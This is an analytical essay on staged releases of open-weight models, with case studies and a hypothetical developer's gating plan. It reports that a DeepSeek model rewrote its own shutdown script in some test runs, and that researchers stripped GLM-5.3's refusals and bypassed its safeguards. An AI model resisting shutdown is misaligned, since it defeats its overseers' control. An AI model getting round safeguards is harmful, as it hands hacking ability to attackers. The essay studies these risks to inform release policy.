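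Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using this stage to prepare for open release will usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. They infer that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. This seems too optimistic, because criminals who fear a ban or a police report would still have a reason to disguise it, and those who expect the weights to be public next month could wait for them instead.

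With approved downloads, selected users receive the model's weights. If they report back, the developer learns how the model behaves on other people's machines, with tools and changes that its own service doesn't support. Identity checks and contracts are the only controls left. The developer cannot take back any copy it hands out, although Zhang marks public release of the weights as the irreversible step. If each approved user has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 users and 63% with 200.

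After the weights are public, the developer can no longer control how people use the model and learns about that use only from what users choose to publish. This stage adds the risk of any harm that the earlier controls had prevented.

### Moving on when the evidence supports it

Thinking Machines proposed in July 2026 that each stage should widen access "only when the evidence supports it". The developer would choose the most open option that the evidence justifies, then use what it learns to plan the next stage. The stages need not follow the order above or end with open weights. For example, defenders might get fine-tuning access before the public can use the model. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws, and early access would support this kind of work.

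The proposal treats safety as dependent on both the model and the world it enters. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable once companies have patched their systems, so a developer can withhold the weights now and still publish them later. But defenders improve by working with capable models, and widening access also lets in people who might misuse them. The company proposes giving defenders access first and monitoring everyone else.

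Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet settled how strong the evidence for each step must be, how much doubt is acceptable, which developments should halt the process or how to measure society's readiness. A staged release consists mostly of these decisions. Without clear criteria, a developer under commercial pressure can interpret the evidence as supporting whatever it had planned to do. The company has promised a more detailed framework. It justified publishing Inkling by comparing it with existing open models, so it had not yet tried the proposal on a model near the frontier.

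In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues ask how much access each model should ever have, whereas Thinking Machines asks when a model should move to wider access. In their tiered approach, most models can remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a defined safety threshold but offers clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers may download it. They compare this restricted access to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, repositories of genetic and medical data that admit approved researchers and hold them to security standards. Other users could work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can experiment with the model but not copy its weights.

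The comparison with medical data suggests that institutions can check large numbers of researchers. It is less reassuring about leaks, because gpt-oss-120b is a single download that fits on an ordinary memory stick, and anyone who obtained a copy could use it for any purpose, including hacking. The sandbox avoids this problem but prevents some of the research that people want weights for.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that running these channels takes continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. They want committed open developers to pay for this, and to help people adopt existing open models instead of always releasing stronger ones. They also say some future models may fall outside every safe tier, so most of the world would have no access to them. They consider this a natural result of managing risk seriously, especially if governments and safety institutes agree on it.

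Their approach needs common thresholds, which they want government AI safety institutes to help develop while formal international standards catch up.

### What a gate needs

A gate is the decision point between two stages. Tests at a gate should cover the risks of the next stage, since the controls that made the current one safe may no longer be in place. A good record from Model M's filters is a reason to admit more API customers but not to publish the weights, because people who download them won't run the filters.

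DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model on the company's own service and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The evidence required depends on the model's capability, according to *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the best open one. If the model matches or beats the best open one but is still behind the global frontier, DeepSeek has to compare it with the company's red lines, test it without guardrails, obtain explicit approval and consider a staged release. If the model is at the frontier, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety. The strictness of this rule depends on how DeepSeek defines "sufficient", which it should do before it sees a model's scores.

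Under METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, developers compare the measured risk with predefined tiers and check whether their safeguards are good enough for that level. They leave a larger safety margin when they are less certain, and they obtain an independent assessment. When a developer moves to open weights, the margin has to cover future tampering as well as errors in the tests.

The people who decide whether to release a model should not be those whose bonuses depend on the launch. At DeepSeek, an ethics committee must approve models that match or surpass the best open ones, Inc. Russia reports. The committee has at least seven members and can include outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. Outside experts help most if they can delay a release, because a company can overrule advisers who have no vote.

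Governments can also take part in a staged release. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, a closed model, at the US government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. It shared the partners' details with the authorities. The Department of Commerce approved the general launch after further testing, according to Nair (2026), in *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model*. Under the voluntary framework behind this arrangement, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

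Finally, the developer must write down what would stop the process and what it would do next. DeepSeek can delay a release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. While the weights are private, a developer can also withdraw access it has already granted. Nair reports that Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models and lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

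Model M's developer appoints a committee of seven, two of them from outside the company, and lets either outside member delay a decision by two weeks. The developer skips the stage in which approved users download the weights, because the weights might leak. The figures in its plan are illustrative.

| Move to the next stage | Evidence required | Minimum time in the current stage | What stops the move |
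|---|---|---|---|
| Staff to 30 vetted security testers | Every test in the original plan is complete | 2 weeks | The weights turn up on an unapproved machine |
| Vetted testers to 1,000 API customers | Testers get no further into practice networks than with Model B | 4 weeks | A tester completes an intrusion that Model B cannot |
| 1,000 customers to everyone | Monitoring catches 45 of 50 attacks staged by hired testers | 4 weeks | A confirmed intrusion using Model M |
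| General access to hosted fine-tuning | 60,000 customers, and staff have reviewed every alert | 4 weeks | Misuse rises faster than staff can investigate it |
| Hosted fine-tuning to open weights | Software makers have fixed 80% of the flaws that testers reported | 4 weeks | Any fine-tuned version solves 50 exercises |

If the required evidence hasn't arrived when the minimum time is up, the model stays at its current stage. The score of 47 still applies after the model passes the last gate, so the committee has to decide whether what it has learned justifies publishing a model that began in the yellow zone.

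### How long a stage should last

A stage has to last long enough for misuse to happen and for somebody to notice it. With more customers, a rare user is likely to appear sooner, but an attack still takes just as long. If criminals spend three weeks inside a network and the victim takes another month to discover them, a four-week stage could end before the developer hears about the first intrusion. Model M's developer reduces this problem by searching its own logs instead of waiting for victims to report attacks, but it will still miss attacks that look like ordinary security work.

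According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the welfare effects of delaying open weights, giving defenders early access helps only if they use the model before attackers obtain an adequate substitute. Suppose that once defenders have access to Model M, the share of its potential victims with unfixed flaws halves every month. The first month protects half of these people, the second another quarter, and the fourth only about 6%. If a rival publishes an equally capable open model after three months, withholding Model M's weights for a fourth protects hardly anyone, because attackers can use the rival's model instead.

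Staging therefore keeps its value mainly until a substitute arrives. The UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber skills, which is roughly how long a closed model has before a substitute arrives if it is the first to reach a new level. Model M is only a little better than Model B, so its rivals could match it sooner. Its stages take at least 18 weeks, or about four months, so attackers may already have something as good by the time the developer reaches the last gate. Publishing would then add less risk, but the delay would also have provided less protection.

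The time between announcement and publication can overstate the defenders' head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when it offers hosted access, when it publishes the weights, and when each kind of user has it working. A bank with a security team might use Model M within days, while a small hospital might lack the staff to do so for months. Even published weights are of little use to a hospital without enough memory and processors to run them. Developers' delays before publishing weights have varied widely, from 11 days for Kimi K3 to 264 days for the largest version of GPT-2.

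Staging also holds back people who would use the model well. Hosted access doesn't help defenders who can't send confidential files to an outside server, and safety filters may block defenders' work. Thinking Machines wants stages to move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant. The developer can overlap stages to save time, for example by letting defenders fine-tune the model while the first customers are still testing the API. But it should not release open weights before the evidence from earlier stages is in.

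### Dividing, locking and encrypting the model

Casper and colleagues describe three technical arrangements that would let people run part of a model themselves while its developer keeps some control. They treat these as possible steps towards open release, because none lets a user run the whole model independently.

In split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can refuse to run its layers for someone who misuses the model. But a language model uses all its layers to generate each token, so the two computers must exchange data every time. If an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds longer.

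An attacker can also try to reconstruct the hidden layers from the data the server sends back. This is easy when the model is small and the developer hides only a small portion of it. Researchers don't understand well how the effort required changes with the size of the model or the share that is hidden. Hiding more layers might make the attack harder, but it also moves more of the computing to the server, until the arrangement is hardly different from an API.

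Hardware locking ties the model to particular secure processors, which check that they are authorised to run it. Users would need specialised equipment, and developers would need to maintain a system for certifying that equipment as chips and models change. Casper and colleagues think developers with fewer resources may be unable to use the method, and expect it to be useful in niche applications at best.

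The third arrangement relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer would publish an encrypted model and keep the only means of encrypting inputs for it. Users would have to send every request to the developer first, and the developer could refuse some. Existing systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

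*Beyond the Binary* mentions a simpler use of encryption, Deep-Lock, which scrambles a model's weights so that only people with a key can use them properly. But an authorised user could copy the unlocked model, so the method protects weights in storage or transit better than it prevents misuse by someone with a key. For a large model, hosted access is still the practical way to widen use while keeping control.

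### Use under monitoring and use without it

The main weakness of staged release is that users know the developer is watching. Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, so some dangerous users do turn up on monitored services. But the most careful ones may stay away, use the API only for the harmless parts of a project, or wait for the weights. Model M's developer would therefore have a strong reason to stop if it saw an attack during a hosted stage, but seeing none would be much weaker evidence about what will happen after release.

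A model's behaviour can also change when its guardrails are removed. Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Testing only the guarded version would have underestimated the unguarded rate by a factor of more than three. This is one test of one model, but the same problem applies to any release stage that runs with filters that downloaders will remove.

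Tse and colleagues suggest that after an open release, developers can monitor comparable hosted models for abuse and infer how people might be misusing downloaded ones. Developers can discover new kinds of misuse this way, but they can't tell how common each kind is among people who moved to open weights to avoid being monitored.

A developer can narrow the gap by letting vetted testers fine-tune the model and use it without filters, and telling them to act as criminals would. This shows what a skilled person could do, but not how many people would want to. Model M's developer therefore uses the hosted stages to revise its estimates of how attacks succeed, but it doesn't lower its forecast of 120 attacks a year just because it caught nobody.

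## What staged releases have shown

Model M's developer expects its hosted stages to produce evidence that could change its decision. Four real releases partly test that expectation: OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, which was new, and the company worried that people would use it for phishing emails and other deception. OpenAI had trained four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion weights, and it published the smallest immediately and the others in May, August and November. According to OpenAI (2024), the staged release was meant to give people time to study the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate each release before the next.

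Model M's plan keeps the weights private until the last stage, whereas OpenAI published weights at every stage and limited the danger by starting with the weakest version. Because OpenAI had no usage logs, it had to look for misuse by searching public forums and asking outside researchers to experiment.

OpenAI described the results in its 2019 report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* and in the announcement of the largest version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the models on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-weight version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last increase in size added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI wrote that this made it more inclined to publish the largest version.

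In this case, a finding from the staging period was relevant to the decision. The argument was about marginal risk, with OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline. By the same reasoning, the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had already published in August, deserved more caution because it had added 0.65 points.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four extremist ideologies and concluded that extremist groups could use it to produce propaganda. The model's output became harder to detect as the model grew. A simple classifier distinguished it from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest version and 74% for the largest. OpenAI built a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest version, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone.

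Suppose one online post in 100 comes from GPT-2 and the detector is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and human text. In 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be synthetic.

OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 in public forums but no sign that they had carried it out. It later wrote that seeing no significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full model. The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence, because a spammer running a downloaded model has no reason to announce it. Still, OpenAI was probably right that there was no significant misuse, since GPT-2's text wandered and contradicted itself, and most fraudsters could write a better email themselves.

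The delay in releasing the largest version of GPT-2 also became much less effective before it ended. In August 2019, two Brown University graduate students published their own 1.5-billion-weight replica, which they said had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI held back the original for about ten more weeks.

OpenAI used a different approach for GPT-3 in 2020, offering it only through an API so that it could adjust access if harmful uses appeared. The company later worked with Microsoft to find and block state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI says it could not have done if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. This shows that state-backed hackers sometimes use monitored services, but there were few open models of similar quality at the time, and hackers have more choice now.

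### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on February 24, 2023. It sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't remove the ones people were already sharing with each other.

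These were base models, which Meta had not trained to refuse harmful requests, so the main safeguards were the application form and the licence. Both became irrelevant to anyone who used the link.

Meta later said that it had received over 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA. If each approved user had a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, the illustrative rate used for Model M, approving just 1,000 requests would make at least one leak about 99% likely (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). Checking applicants more carefully would lower the rate, but a programme meant to serve researchers around the world would still have many recipients.

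By mid-March a programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and a Stanford University team had spent less than $600 fine-tuning that version to follow instructions. Meta could not have learned this from its own tests. It found out after it had lost control of the weights, when the information could help only with the next model.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses. The leak did not make Meta more restrictive, but these events don't show whether it persuaded the company that restricting access was pointless or whether Meta would have opened Llama 2 anyway.

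### Kimi K3 and a test before the weights

Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability.

They ran ExploitBench, the test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program of the attacker's choice on the target. The table combines figures from UK AISI and CAISI with more precise scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

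| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (closed), average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. The institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access.

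One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success. The result of zero out of 41 is also uncertain, since a model that achieved code execution on 7% of such tasks would still score zero about one time in 20.

The assessors called their results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a route that its designers deliberately included. As TechInformed notes, later steps in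 the network also take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 of 32 is less than halfway in difficulty.

The finding on safeguards needs fewer caveats. The closed models ran without their external safeguards, as in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 ran with its own safeguards, but they did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27 as planned. The model would not have qualified for immediate publication under a rule like Model M's, which allows an increase of 5% over the best open model, because its ExploitBench score was 32% above GLM-5.2's. Moonshot had a commercial reason to keep to its date. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Open weights let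 other companies run the model for the customers Moonshot couldn't serve. The licence requires some of those companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but the conditions TechInformed describes are commercial and don't limit misuse.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model before releasing its weights, which gave defenders four days to act on an independent hacking assessment before the weights were out. Defenders had no such assessment before GLM-5.2's weights came out. The arrangement also limited the testing. The published assessment covers Moonshot's hosted model but no version that testers had fine-tuned for hacking, so it measured what a customer could get from Kimi K3 rather than what a determined downloader could. Moonshot could have avoided this limit by giving the institutes the weights in advance.

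Opinions about the danger depended on which result people looked at. A week after the launch, *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion column in Semafor, said Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of much damage. The zero out of 41 result supports that view, and Anthropic's later tests, in which Kimi K3 never fully hijacked a program, were consistent with it. The completed network attack is harder to dismiss for a small firm with outdated software and nobody watching its network, the kind of victim Model M's developer worries about.

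### GLM-5.3 and a delay for safety

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back its weights. The company said it needed about two more weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The card calls this ability "emergent", which is only partly accurate. Axios reports that Z.AI deliberately had the model practise security tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company had rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its ability to turn them into working attacks grew more than intended.

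Z.AI's own scores show that difference. ExploitGym, listed in the table, is a set of 869 tasks in which a model must build an attack within a time limit.

| Test, as Z.AI reported it | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
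| ExploitGym (attacks built in six hours) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, but its lead over Fable 5 is smaller than the score's standard error of about 0.9 points, so it is little evidence that GLM-5.3 is better. On the other two tests, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results, but the best closed models were still far ahead.

All of that improvement came from post-training, because GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.AI had published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so anyone with enough skill, data and computing power could have started from the same place. CAISI's July assessment measured GLM-5.2 as published. Within weeks, Z.AI had trained it to more than twice its ExploitBench score, which shows that a test of the published version can greatly underestimate what further training can achieve. OpenAI had barely improved gpt-oss-120b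 with hacking practice, and a developer that took this as the usual result would have badly underestimated GLM-5.2.

During the delay, selected security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company planned to widen access in steps and reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that others could pay for access from launch, through an API or subscriptions starting at $18 a month. The delay therefore restricted downloading the model much more than using it. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious, some in the Linux kernel.

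Z.AI published the full model's weights on August 28, two weeks after the launch. The day before, it had released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the permissive MIT licence.

### What the two weeks changed

The Standard lists three protections that Z.AI said it had added for GLM-5.3: software to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is stored in the weights, so people who download the model can leave out the other two. Z.AI acknowledged at launch that it would lose control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

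GLM-5.2 came with an MIT licence, but GLM-5.3's licence also requires certain very large hosting businesses to pass a Z.AI security review before using the model commercially. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the threshold at $10 billion of revenue in twelve months. A review could make the biggest cloud services run filters, which would protect many ordinary users, but the requirement doesn't apply to smaller hosts and criminals would ignore it.

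The model card lists 16 capability benchmarks and no safety benchmarks. It gives no refusal rates, no comparison of the model before and after the two-week delay, and no scores for a version without refusals. Z.AI had disclosed even less for GLM-5.2, when CAISI noted that the company had published nothing on hacking. The capability scores measured the problem that had led to the delay, but not the remedy. Cornelißen concluded the day after the release that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved.

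On September 17, 20 days after the weights came out, CAISI, an outside tester, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. It put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

Anthropic published its own tests on September 29. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete attacks in 410 runs of ExploitBench (12%), while Anthropic's restricted Mythos model produced 56 (14%). Chance could easily produce that difference. On a harder private test of full program hijacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, Mythos 6% and Kimi K3 0%.

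As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. After the researchers altered a copy to remove its refusals, it refused only 6% of these requests. They also used simple techniques to get past the unmodified model's safeguards in most attempts. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, concluded that these lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors, but said defenders can benefit too. The extra training may have made GLM-5.3 harder to misuse than it would have been on August 14, but not hard enough to withstand these attacks.

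Anthropic found that GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller model, could combine known flaws into a working attack for $20.40 in usage fees. A developer that delays its largest model should also test the smaller ones it trained by similar methods, because attackers may prefer a model that is cheaper to run.

In October Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. The model refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a different test, so closed models kept a large lead on long attacks.

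Irregular also found a reason to doubt the scores for finding flaws. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed code from memory, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, so the model may have recognised known flaws instead of discovering them. Z.AI blocked most websites during its CyberGym tests, but that doesn't prevent a model from remembering answers. The result casts less doubt on the attack-building scores, because Anthropic's tests independently found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos at building attacks.

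### Comparing the four

| | GPT-2, largest version | LLaMA | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From announcement to public weights | 264 days | About a week, by leak | 11 days | 14 days |
| Who tested it in between | OpenAI and partner universities | Approved researchers | UK and US government institutes | Z.AI and selected security partners |
| End date fixed in advance | No | Meta had planned no open release | Yes | Approximately |
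| Published before the weights | Studies of credibility, extremist use and detection | Meta's own benchmark scores | Independent hacking assessment | Z.AI's hacking scores, nothing on safeguards |
| What people found afterwards | Little evidence of misuse | Cheap fine-tuned versions within weeks | No full hijacks in Anthropic's tests | Near Mythos at building attacks, with weak safeguards |

Of the four developers, only GPT-2's left the end date open and explained how findings between stages had influenced its choice. It had more time and a weaker model than the other three, and little competition. None of the four cancelled a planned release because of what it learned between stages. That could mean that every model was safe enough to publish, or that findings were unlikely to stop a release once the company had announced it.

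Fixing a release date in advance tells defenders when to expect the weights and lets customers plan. But if the developer will keep the date whatever the tests find, the tests can help outsiders prepare but cannot affect the release decision. Z.AI tied its date to finishing its assessments, and might have postponed again if they had gone badly. However, it did not publish what result would have led it to postpone, and it released the weights on schedule.

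### A real precaution or too short to matter

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told The Standard that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so it is not fully independent, but the point doesn't depend on its impartiality. Kimi K3's hacking results had not delayed the release of its weights a month earlier. Z.AI held back its most capable model in a competitive market, told the public why, and gave security partners access to it first.

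The defensive benefit may also have reached people whom the American programmes missed. The organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but volunteers who maintain small open-source projects were unlikely to be included. Z.AI argued that such people should have strong defensive tools too, and two weeks of scanning could help them find flaws before attackers had the model.

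Two weeks is little time to fix those flaws, though. As with Model M earlier, assume that the share of potential victims with unfixed flaws halves every month once defenders have access. Then 14 days of access protects about 28% of potential victims, and 11 days about 22%. Four months, the shortest lag AISI measured between closed and open models on cyber skills, would protect about 94%. Z.AI's delay added roughly a tenth to that four-month head start.

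Some also argue that the release mattered less than the headlines suggested. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* used Kimi K3's result of zero out of 41 to suggest that alarm about open models might exceed the threat. That inference was reasonable in August, but Anthropic's 50 complete attacks with GLM-5.3 have since weakened it. Cornelißen makes a better argument, based on hardware requirements. The uncompressed model takes up about 1,500 GB and even the most heavily compressed version needs 217 GB, so someone able to run it could more easily have paid $20 for access to a commercial model.

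Attackers care about more than cost. Cornelißen also notes that no provider can cut off a model that people host themselves. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, but the concern is reasonable about attackers whose accounts a provider would otherwise close.

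The delay was a genuine precaution, but evidence suggests it hardly changed the outcome. By the end of August, people could download a model that built attacks nearly as well as Mythos and remove its refusals, much as they could have on August 14. Some flaws were probably fixed in between, but nobody has published a count, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

Z.AI could have learned more from the same two weeks. The institutes took seven days to produce a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. If Z.AI had given them GLM-5.3's weights on August 14, they could probably have reported before the public release on the model's hacking ability and how easily its refusals could be removed. A full assessment takes longer. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 took about three weeks. Delaying the release by another week or so might therefore have given Z.AI most of the findings that became public in September,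 while it could still act on them.

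## Making the release decision, publishing the evidence and meeting the law

Suppose Model M gets through all its hosted stages without a serious incident. Its developer now has test scores, an estimate of expected harm and about four months of records from real users, and must decide whether to publish the weights. As before, Model M's figures are illustrative.

### Combining the evidence

| Evidence | What the developer found | What remains uncertain |
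|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Model M solves 47 exercises after hostile fine-tuning, against 42 for Model B and a red limit of 50 | How much further a richer attacker could take it |
| Risk estimate | Publishing adds $13 million to $104 million of harm a year, with a best guess of $32 million | Nearly every input |
| Hosted stages | No confirmed intrusion, and testers got no further into practice networks than with Model B | What people would do without monitoring |

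Model M's developer treats its red limit as nuclear regulators treat theirs, so a test score of 50 would rule out publication whatever the other evidence. Below 50, the developer uses the harm estimate and the results of the hosted stages to help it choose between publishing, waiting and keeping the model on its own servers. If it converted all three kinds of evidence into scores and averaged them, a low harm estimate could cancel out a dangerous test result, although the estimate involves far more guesswork.

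After the hosted stages, the advisers change one number in the estimate. They lower their best guess for an attack's success rate from 3% to 2.5%, because testers did no better with Model M than with Model B. At 120 attacks a year and $20 million per success, the expected loss is $60 million a year, which is $20 million more than without Model M. They leave the high estimate at 6%, and the range as wide as before, because 30 testers working for a few weeks can't show what criminals might build around the model in three years.

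### When the evidence disagrees

Model M has stayed below its red limit, but the top of its risk range is five times the best guess. The developer would do better to ask whether further evidence could change the decision, and what would be lost by waiting for it, than to rely on either figure alone. Staying below the limit is not enough to justify publishing, because one score doesn't fully describe the risk. But a developer that always acted on the highest plausible estimate would hardly ever publish anything.

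Suppose defenders and other users would gain $50 million a year from having the weights. If the best guess of $20 million a year in added harm is right, publishing produces a net gain of $30 million a year, or $150 million over five years. If the high estimate of $104 million is right, it produces a net loss of $54 million a year, or $270 million over five years. The developer gives the high estimate a 30% chance of being right. The expected value of publishing now is 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 270 = $24 million, so publishing looks slightly better than withholding.

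If a month of further tests would reveal which estimate is right, the developer would publish only in the good case and would lose one month of its benefit. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.7 × 147.5, or about $103 million. This is over four times the value of publishing immediately, because the developer can't take back a model it has already published.

Real tests don't separate the two cases this cleanly, and the $50 million figure is as uncertain as the harm. If the tests couldn't change the decision, waiting for them would only delay the benefits. A developer that postpones a release should therefore name the test it is waiting for and the date it expects the result.

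Running more hacking exercises would not help Model M's developer much. At a score of 47%, the developer would need about 1,060 exercises, more than ten times as many as it has, to bring the top of the 95% confidence interval below 50%. Spending more than the original $100,000 on fine-tuning would be more informative, although the result would still be a minimum estimate of the model's hacking ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously when people can tamper with it.

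If a model instead scores above its red limit but the harm estimate is low, the developer should still withhold the weights. The limit may have been too strict, but the developer should change it only for its next model, after outside review, because a limit has no effect if the company can relax it whenever a model exceeds it.

A worst-case score should also count for more than a trial with no observed misuse, since the customers knew that the developer was watching. But if someone used Model M for an intrusion during the trial, good test scores would be no reason to continue. The developer would need to find out what its tests had missed, add it to them, and test the model again.

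### Who signs off

The developers of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, separate advice on a release from the decision itself. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the people who decide receive a recommendation from the safety and security lead and the full report of the team's manual tests, so they can see whether the evidence supports the recommendation.

Model M's developer requires more approval for steps it can't reverse. A majority of its seven-member committee can widen hosted access. Publishing the weights also requires written agreement from the head of testing and both outside members, so any one of the three can block it. Each member records a reason, and the developer publishes any dissent. This gives one overcautious person a lot of power, but the model stays available on the developer's servers in the meantime.

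If a company ignores its own committee, outsiders have few ways to intervene. Zhang notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States recognise restrictions on releasing frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that neither has a clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

### What a release report should contain

Outsiders can judge a release decision only if they can see how the developer reached it. The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a checklist for model cards. Developers would state the number of test questions, the date of testing, and whether people or another AI model graded the answers. They would also state whether testers had confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards and, if known, how much training that takes.

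Model M's report needs more than that, because its safety case depends on a worst-case test.

| Item | Entry for Model M (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Limits | Green up to 42, red from 50, both set before the first test |
| Version | The exact file intended for publication, identified by a checksum |
| Test settings | 100 exercises, ten attempts at each, 1 million tokens per attempt; any success counts |
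| Fine-tuning | $100,000 and one month; 38 solved without refusals, 44 after hacking practice, 47 with a repaired tool |
| Baseline | Model B with the same training and the same repaired tool: 42 |
| Tests that failed | Attempts lost to a dropped connection, and how the testers fixed it |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 37 to 57 for the score; $13 million to $104 million a year for added harm |
| Durability | Fastest removal of refusals in 100 runs: 40 training steps |
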